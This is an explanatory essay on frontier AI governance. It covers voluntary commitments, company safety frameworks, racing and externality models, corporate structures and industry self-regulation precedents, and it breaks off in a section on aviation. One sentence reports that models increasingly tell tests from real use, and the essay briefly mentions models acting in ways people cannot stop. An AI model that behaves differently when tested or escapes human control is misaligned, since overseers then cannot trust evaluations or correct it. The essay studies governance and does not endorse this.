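# The limits of voluntary self-regulation and post-deployment safeguards in frontier AI governance

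## What is voluntary self-regulation of frontier AI, and what do its critics claim?

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the chatbots, coding agents and other systems that companies build on them. A small number of companies, called developers, train these models. Each developer decides whether and how anyone may use its models, and developers also set most of the rules meant to keep the models from causing severe harm. Under self-regulation, companies write, interpret and enforce the rules that bind them, alone or through an industry body. Their main tool is the voluntary commitment, a public promise about conduct that no law requires a company to make or keep. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare, found that AI risk management remains largely voluntary,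 although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

A frontier model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out a damaging cyberattack, or act on its own in ways that people can no longer stop. Critics of self-regulation think promises are too weak a protection against harms this large, and that fixes to a model already in use come too late. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a model is developed and released, and who is in charge at each stage.

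### From training to release, and after

In a training run, a network learns to predict text by adjusting its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. In post-training, the developer then refines the model for particular tasks and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer decides when to start a run and how large to make it. By contrast, anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate first, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They discussed a similar licence for AI training as an option for governments.

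Testing comes next. Some tests measure dangerous abilities directly. In others, known as red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer chooses the tests, decides which outsiders may take part, and judges whether the results are good enough. Bengio and colleagues report that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

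A model can have significant effects outside a company before anyone outside has access to it. Employees often use a model before customers do, and Anderljung and colleagues observed that this internal deployment blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might never release a model, and instead sell only what the model helps it invent. Thieves can also steal the weights at this stage.

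Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own computers and let people send requests through an app or a programming interface, which allows them to filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Or they can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. The safeguards on such an open-weight model are easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Sometimes outsiders publish the weights without the developer's permission. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week.

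A model's abilities keep changing after release, as developers update it, customers train it further on their own data or connect it to new tools, and users find better ways of asking. For example, telling language models to reason step by step considerably improved the answers of models already on the market. Faults also surface late. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Post-deployment mitigations are measures that detect, limit or correct harm from a model already in use, such as adding a filter, banning an account or releasing a corrected version. The developer decides on these too, as long as it still controls the copies of the model.

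### The promises

In July 2023 President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and announced that they had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called these a "critical step". The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies promised to red-team new models with help from independent experts, work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments, protect unreleased weights against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, prioritize research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build systems that help with problems like cancer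 and climate change. The red-teaming item also includes research on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and on making safeguards against misuse hold up under attack.

The commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded products in use that summer, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. None of the eight commitments included a promise to hold back a model that did badly in testing. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. On 12 September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial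 Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

Meanwhile, individual developers began publishing safety frameworks, which set out how they would identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that ministers encouraged other developers to publish their policies before the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025) notes that OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

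Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to apply stated safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give a person with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI also judges whether the model has reached the threshold and what counts as sufficient.

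The Seoul summit turned this practice of a few companies into a joint promise. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Only three had already released a detailed framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

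Signatories to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it they would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below them. Their strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", they cannot keep risks below the thresholds. This goes well beyond the White House list, but the document leaves much to the companies, which set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing the risks, which a company could presumably do by explaining that none take part.

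METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Outside scores for how well companies have kept the promises on the White House list vary widely from one company to the next.

### From promise to legal duty

Voluntary commitments with the same wording can bind companies to very different degrees. One example is a developer's statement that it will not release a model that can help novices make biological weapons until adequate safeguards are in place.

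A company can rewrite the sentence if it appears only in the company's own framework, and all twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 survey provide for updates. An industry standard would put the sentence into a common text that no single firm can change, and an auditor could check every firm against it. Such standards are still at an early stage for frontier AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) offers recommendations for future risk-management standards. Standards are usually voluntary as well, though lawmakers often build on them. European product-safety law has relied on standards for technical detail since the 1980s.

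A promise to a government, like those made at the White House and in Seoul, gives a company a powerful observer and perhaps a deadline, but neither text contains a penalty for breaking it. California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including the thresholds that the developer itself uses to identify catastrophic risk. The developer still decides much of the content, but departing from it is now a breach of the law. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that OpenAI has set out its protocols in a governance framework that follows California's act. Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code is backed by a binding act.

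### The critics' argument

Days after the Seoul announcement, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the newsletter *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. It argued that companies can violate these policies without serious repercussions, and that the pressure for profit can wear down safety practices even where intentions are good. One reader replied that this was too simple. A company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and it may face claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading its shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures. The reader agreed that legislation would be much stronger, but disagreed about how much a promise is worth without it.

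Spelled out in full, the critics' case has five premises:

1. Frontier models can cause or enable severe harm, or will soon be able to.
2. Their developers decide how far to guard against that harm.
3. Neither the developers' incentives nor their promises ensure that they will guard against it enough.
4. Measures taken after release cannot make up the difference, because they come after the harm or miss copies that the developer does not control.
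5. The technical means of making a model safe, and of showing that it is safe, are immature and underfunded. This covers robustness, interpretability and controllability, the degree to which people can restrict, correct or stop a system when they choose.

From these the critics conclude that present governance is insufficient.

Each premise can be true or false independently of the others. Someone might think that developers have strong reasons to be careful, since a catastrophe would ruin them, and still hold that nobody yet knows how to verify that a model is safe. The claim about later fixes may be right for open-weight models but much weaker for a model that its developer can switch off. The argument depends more on the premise about incentives and promises than on the one about immature science. If incentives and promises did ensure enough protection, the argument would fail even with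 immature science, because a sufficiently careful developer would withhold any model it could not verify as safe. The argument could still hold if the science were excellent, because companies might decline to pay to use it.

Even if voluntary governance is insufficient, the regulation that critics usually want would not necessarily be an improvement. Anderljung and colleagues, who favoured government intervention, warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology and that regulators with too little expertise could fall under the industry's influence.

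In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave three reasons why policymakers should not rely on self-regulation. Two concern incentives: developers' interests differ from the public's, and some of the costs fall on outsiders whom a developer may be unable to compensate. The other reason is that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. This objection does not depend on most of the list above, because it would hold even if every developer were scrupulously careful.

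The argument against relying on voluntary self-regulation took shape in 2023. A paper that year by Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft writing without their employers' endorsement, based its case on three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to stop people misusing a deployed model, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. The paper called self-regulation an important first step but judged it unlikely to be enough. It also said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety.

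Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that too little AI research concerned safety. They reported that safety accounted for only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications, and asked major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also thought existing governance plans fell "critically short". Until regulation was complete, they wanted companies to make detailed if-then commitments and submit them to independent scrutiny. The paper, first circulated in 2023, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. The Seoul announcement came the next day and included such commitments, but little independent scrutiny. Bengio welcomed it in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), adding that other regulatory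 measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

Some of what the two papers treated as future possibilities has since happened. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how, in 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Governance has also changed, through the laws of 2025 and 2026 and the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Critics are no longer the only ones who say that companies cannot manage these risks alone. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough" and called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop.

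## Why might a for-profit developer provide too little safety?

Even companies run by conscientious people may provide less safety than the public would want, because outsiders bear much of the harm, rivals are racing, outsiders cannot see what the developer sees, and the developer judges whether its own safety measures are adequate. Critics often treat these reasons as one. In 2024, for instance, Brookings published a warning about a "race to the bottom" in which some firms neglect safety for profit and society bears the harm. But competition and harm to outsiders are separate problems, since a company with no rivals could still harm others, and rivals might race even if they suffered fully from any disaster they caused.

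### Harm that falls on outsiders

A negative externality is a cost that a business imposes on people who are not party to its transactions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with car brakes. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a fault that could lengthen their stopping distance. A driver injured because of such a fault might buy another make next time, but the fault could also injure a pedestrian, who was never a customer and so cannot respond by buying from a competitor.

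Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers. Courts buy software for assessing defendants, but if the software is biased, it hurts the defendants. The victims of a weapon built with a model's help may never have used the model. It is also hard to make the developer pay for the harm. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have no single culprit. Others could be larger than any company or insurer could pay for. If a $100 billion loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm has no additional financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion loss.

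Plenty of safety work pays for itself, since a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. But a for-profit developer will probably provide too little of the safety work that mainly protects people who aren't its customers. For example, a filter on dangerous biology questions costs money to run and sometimes annoys legitimate scientists, and most of the people it protects will never know about it.

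### Racing between rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can be dangerous even when every competitor suffers the consequences. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which varies randomly between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

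Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) in the first case and zero in the second.

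With two teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formula gives full safety and no risk of disaster. With five teams and the same values, the risk is 60 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent if losing matters half as much to the teams (*e* = 0.5). Risk also falls as μ rises, because winning then depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team case with no initial risk, letting each team learn its own capability raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33 per cent, and letting both learn everything raises it to about 42 per cent. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking more risk. When capabilities are public, the leading team can maintain a safety level of only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its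 own safety to overtake it.

That result weakens the case for openness as the remedy, though the information in the model is about capability, and openness about precautions could have quite different effects. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

The model has a single finish line and one winner, so it poorly describes an industry where several companies sell similar products and keep overtaking each other. Askell and colleagues thought that an endless race to stay ahead would still give companies a reason to hurry if leading brings at least a moderate advantage. They conceded that leading may not bring one. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that later entrants often do better.

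### What outsiders cannot see

A developer will find it hard to charge extra for safety that its customers cannot recognise. In the standard economic account, companies have a reason to invest in safety because buyers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. This works only if buyers know which products are unsafe. Askell and colleagues compared AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot check. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer's model from a hasty rival's, the careful developer pays for testing and gets nothing back. Customers could wait to see which models fail, but this is a bad way to learn about irreversible failures. Regulators who lack the same information may be too strict or too lenient.

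A developer knows things about its models that outsiders do not, such as unpublished test results, internal accidents and how many days its testers had, and a law could require it to disclose them. But developers also do not fully understand their own models, and a disclosure rule cannot reveal what nobody knows. An overconfident company may therefore underinvest in safety in good faith.

### Judging one's own case

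A developer that sets its own thresholds and judges its own tests also loses revenue if a model fails. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) calls every component of such voluntary commitments "self-referential".

A developer's financial interests can bias its safety decisions even if nobody lies. For example, a model might help a novice with some steps towards a weapon but not others, and someone has to decide whether that help is "meaningful". A company that could lose months of sales has a reason to order more tests after a bad result and to stop testing after a good one. Publishing everything would let outsiders see how the company made the decision, but the company would still make it. Giving the decision to an independent evaluator would remove more of the conflict of interest, unless the evaluator relied on the developer for fees or continued access.

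### A worked example

In an invented example, two firms each choose to be Careful or Fast. If they make the same choice, each earns 50 in revenue. If they differ, the Fast firm earns 80 and the Careful one 20. Being Careful costs a firm 5. Each firm that chooses Fast adds a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000, of which it pays a tenth. Being Fast therefore costs a firm 10 on average (10 per cent of 100). The payoffs are as follows, with Firm A's first in each pair.

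| | Firm B is Careful | Firm B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is Careful** | 45, 45 | 15, 70 |
| **Firm A is Fast** | 70, 15 | 40, 40 |

A earns more by going Fast whatever B does. It earns 70 rather than 45 if B is Careful, and 40 rather than 15 if B is Fast. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The same holds for B, so both go Fast and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 45 if both had been Careful. When both go Fast, the average loss is 200, which the firms could have prevented entirely for 10. The firms pay 20 of that loss and everyone else pays 180.

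The firm's choice depends on what share of the loss it pays. Going Fast always gains the firm 35, from 30 in extra revenue and 5 saved on care, but the firm must also pay its share of the loss of 100. Careful becomes the dominant strategy once that share exceeds 35 per cent.

A firm that could not lose revenue to rivals would take care at any share above 5 per cent, because it would be spending 5 to avoid a larger average loss. Rivalry therefore raises the necessary share from 5 to 35 per cent in this example. Between those two figures, both firms would welcome an agreement to be careful. Below 5 per cent, they would not want one, because each would be better off if both went Fast.

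Suppose, in the same example, that a firm judges for itself whether going Fast is safe enough. It does not know how much danger this adds, but estimates it honestly from its tests. If the firm pays a tenth of any loss, going Fast remains worthwhile for it until the added chance of disaster reaches 35 per cent. If it paid for the whole loss, the threshold would be 3.5 per cent. The public would want a threshold of 0.5 per cent, because care costs only 5 and the extra 30 in revenue merely moves from one firm to the other. Even an honest firm might therefore set its threshold seventy times too high.

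Much depends on the assumption that a Fast firm takes 30 in revenue from a Careful rival. If it took only 4, Careful would be the dominant strategy even at a 10 per cent share. Finding out how much business a developer really loses by taking more care requires empirical evidence, which a payoff table can't provide.

### Can rivals agree to be careful?

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, accepted that competition can produce this trap but thought companies could escape it. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if everyone cheats.

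Trust alone doesn't change the outcome in the example, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still gets more by going Fast (70) than by being careful too (45). Suppose the two firms sign a contract under which a firm that races alone forfeits 30. Racing alone would then leave it with 40, which is less than 45. Each firm now does best by matching the other, so whether they both end up careful or both end up fast depends on whether they trust each other. To move companies towards the better outcome, Askell and colleagues proposed correcting false beliefs about AI development, doing safety research jointly, opening more of the companies' work to oversight, and rewarding higher standards. They distinguished these measures from an agreement to stop competing, which competition law might treat as collusion.

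They also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. The comparison shows that an industry can avoid such a race, but drug companies did so with a lot of help from the law.

Developers had a chance to try cooperation in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, unilaterally committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei looked to coordination among companies and governments to limit the pace of progress. This is roughly what one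 would expect from the payoff table. A company can let inspectors in before its rivals do because this barely slows it down, but it could lose customers if it slowed down alone. ABC News listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to anything more.

### Pressures in the other direction

At a 10 per cent share, going Fast leaves a firm 25 better off whatever its rival does. Several other pressures could change the firm's choice, but only if together they outweighed that gain. Askell and colleagues discussed most of these pressures, but largely in theory and before the present industry existed, so the pressures' combined strength is uncertain.

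A company known for unsafe products can lose customers and attract regulation. This threat matters most to companies that expect to deal with the same people for years, and it is best at deterring failures that are visible and traceable. A developer that takes a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe will usually not cause one, and its reputation may even improve because it shipped first.

Business customers have more expertise and bargaining power than the public. A bank can demand evidence that a model will not leak its records. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger's misuse of the same model, so its pressure may improve reliability without reducing the externality. Customers can also push developers toward less safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), observed that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models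 have become much more cautious about dangerous questions. She wondered whether competition from more permissive Chinese models would make the companies reconsider.

Staff are harder to replace than customers, and many care about more than profit. The executives' September calls for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, though the resignation may not have caused them. Departures can also leave a company less careful. Rost points out that when OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" safety team in 2024 and senior safety researchers left, nothing outside the company replaced them.

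Insurance helps only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer covered the firm's share of the loss but charged Careful and Fast firms the same premium, the advantage of going Fast would rise from 25 to 35. If the law required firms to insure against the whole loss, and the insurer could recognise a Fast firm and charge it 100 more, both firms would choose to be Careful.

Liability directly affects the share of a loss that a firm pays. Lawsuits may eventually show how large that share is for AI developers, but a court cannot collect more than a company has. In the example, a firm with assets of less than 350 could never pay 35 per cent of the loss. Askell and colleagues argue that discontinuous or very fast progress would weaken liability further, because the harm could occur before the law had adapted.

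Askell and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They did not think this was true of real companies, and they warned that describing companies this way can help make it true.

### Company structure and investor pressure

Directors' duties to shareholders can conflict with a company's mission, so OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to protect their stated missions by changing what their directors may take into account. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to explain the conflict to ABC News. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, they would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

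OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that gives directors more discretion than an ordinary corporation does. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its board could defend withholding a lucrative model as part of that balance, but it could presumably defend releasing the model the same way. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in measuring its own benefit to society, and Anthropic acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to non-stockholders.

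Both companies therefore add a mission-driven body with power over the corporation. OpenAI's structure also rests on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general, which gives public officials some control over it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who expected that control to weaken under pressure. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI later put off going public in 2026, saying it was continuing its safety efforts.

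Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to draft the original design, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually most of the board. They choose their own successors, receive notice of certain major decisions and can ask the company for information. But a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises developers, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reported that the trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026. The charter had no provision for stockholders to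 override the trust, so loops presumed that the agreement contained one.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders received a share class carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, while the trustees kept the right to elect and remove a majority of directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. New investors therefore cannot reduce safety by their votes alone. But Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read the October filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees' shares also carry no vote on general stockholder matters, so to stop a particular release the trustees would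 presumably have to persuade the directors or replace them.

Even investors without votes can put pressure on Anthropic, because it needs money. Its share offering raised about $91.6 billion for the company (Anthropic, 2026). Seven businesses, most of them chip or cloud companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion in October, and its funds before the offering at $131 billion. Those funds and the new money total about $249 billion, less than a third of the commitments. Unless Anthropic can renegotiate, the rest has to come from future revenue or further fundraising.

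A fixed bill affects whether a firm survives, though it does not change which choice earns more in the payoff table. With a bill of 30, either firm could survive on earnings of 45 or 40, but a firm that was careful alone would earn only 15 and fail. Heavy financial commitments could therefore make a well-meaning board more afraid of its firm being the only careful one, even if no shareholder threatened the board.

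There is little precedent, because the few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive. In February 2026, when the trust already existed, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so such a body does not guarantee that a company will keep a particular promise. The trustees may have agreed with the change.

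### Who gets a say?

If each firm in the example paid for the whole loss, both would choose to be careful. But they would still decide what careful means, so Schuett and colleagues' democratic objection would remain.

Rost puts the objection in terms of non-domination, an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life at will and the other has no effective way to challenge it. A tenant whose landlord may evict him on a whim depends on the landlord's goodwill, even if the landlord never evicts anyone. On this view, people whom a powerful model might harm are in the same position, because they cannot review a developer's decision to release it, appeal against the decision or have it overturned.

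Altman has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, similarly objects that nobody elected Altman to make this trade, though it may be a reasonable one. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

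A defender could answer that all companies make decisions that affect strangers. Carmakers, for example, do not consult pedestrians before launching a new model. But pedestrians can sue, and they elect the legislators who can set safety standards for cars. A defender might add that elected governments are free to regulate AI, and that leaving much of it to companies is itself a political choice. That reply has some force, but less where officials settle the terms directly with executives. Rost notes that the White House negotiated the 2023 commitments without public deliberation or a vote in Congress. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that President Trump's 2026 accord with AI companies leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

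Passing a law does not automatically meet the objection either. Rost rated six governance arrangements on a scale from "strong" to "failing". Voluntary commitments failed on both legitimacy and non-domination. The European Union's AI Act, which an elected parliament passed, rated only "strained" on both, partly because civil society groups lack the documents they would need to audit high-risk systems. American regulation of medical devices rated "adequate" on both. These are one analyst's judgements, as Rost acknowledges, and another might score the arrangements differently. But medical device regulation gives some idea of what a power to contest involves. The regulator publishes summaries of its decisions, advisory committees meet in public, and an agency outside the company can take the product off the market.

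## When has an industry regulated itself well, and does AI meet the conditions?

The case for self-regulation starts with expertise. An agency that can take a product off the market has to know which products are dangerous, and many of the people best able to judge frontier AI work for its developers. Governments also tend to adopt new technology slowly, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and whoever oversees AI will probably need to use it. A regulator also can't count on having enough money. Both American parties largely support export controls on AI chips, but in 2025 the agency enforcing them was underfunded and relied on outdated computer systems.

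Ball also worries that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals whose work AI threatens could lobby a central AI regulator for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed human check the output.

Untested rules can also go wrong. Wildeford's example in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* is America's National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews have delayed clean-energy projects for years. If companies try a safeguard first, lawmakers can see whether it works before they require it.

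Wildeford describes a common route from promise to law. One company adopts a policy, as Anthropic did in 2023, and then a group of companies makes similar promises to governments, as in Seoul. The workable practices become the industry norm, and a legislature can impose them on companies that lag behind. California's Senate Bill 53 has since imposed safety frameworks in roughly this way.

A norm can have legal force even without a new statute. If someone sues a developer for negligence, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and the practices of similar companies are evidence of what is reasonable. A developer that skipped a test its rivals all ran would have trouble defending itself. A company can sometimes be liable even when the rest of its industry is just as careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the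 tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug owners did not supply radios.

Aviation had decades to work out its standards, and Wildeford doubts that AI leaves enough time to do the same. Industries have also usually learned from their disasters. A dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to pass a law afterwards. Wildeford therefore supports voluntary commitments as a start but expects stronger measures to be necessary soon.

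### Private regulators with a public licence

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private regulators, each independent of the industry, to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards, and undergo an audit every year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the model could not sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers could also stay out of the scheme, but they would not get this protection from lawsuits. Ball hopes competition between the private regulators would keep costs down and encourage them to try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance.

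Developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all of that regulator's clients would lose their legal protection. But the commission might well hesitate if the regulator covered three of the largest developers, because revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong.

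The protection from lawsuits is a bigger problem. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, noting that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and argues that no firm could pay for everything people do with machine intelligence. But the proposal would have developers pay for less of the harm, which would weaken their incentive to take care. It would also block many of the negligence suits that, according to Wildeford, turn good practice into a legal duty. The private regulators' standards would have to make up for both. As a possible compromise, Ball suggests weakening or ending the protection for the largest harms, such as those above $500 million in property damage. That would preserve more of the incentive to prevent catastrophes, though fewer developers might sign up.

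### Nuclear power: inspection by one's peers

American nuclear power is probably the best-known case of successful self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other reactor owners realised that the public would judge them all by the worst among them. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Around 2010, an inspection team had about 20 members, many of them on loan from other companies' plants, and spent two weeks on site. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

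A bad grade also costs money, because the owners insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with good grades. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that a company must belong to INPO to buy this insurance.

If peer pressure and premiums fail, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can order a plant to close. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. Further inspections and letters did not fix them. The commission shut the plant, an industry panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

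INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, described the industry's progress to a presidential commission in 2010. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its former level. Reactors were also producing 91 per cent of their maximum output, up from 63 per cent.

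Ellis had an interest in presenting INPO well, and higher output is not the same as safety. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, do count INPO among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. Devanney, a critic, calls INPO a bloated monopoly, controlled by the big utilities, with little reason to weigh costs against safety or to welcome new competitors. An AI version could have the same fault if the largest developers wrote standards that smaller ones could not afford to meet.

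### Aviation: learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport crashed into a mountain in Virginia. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

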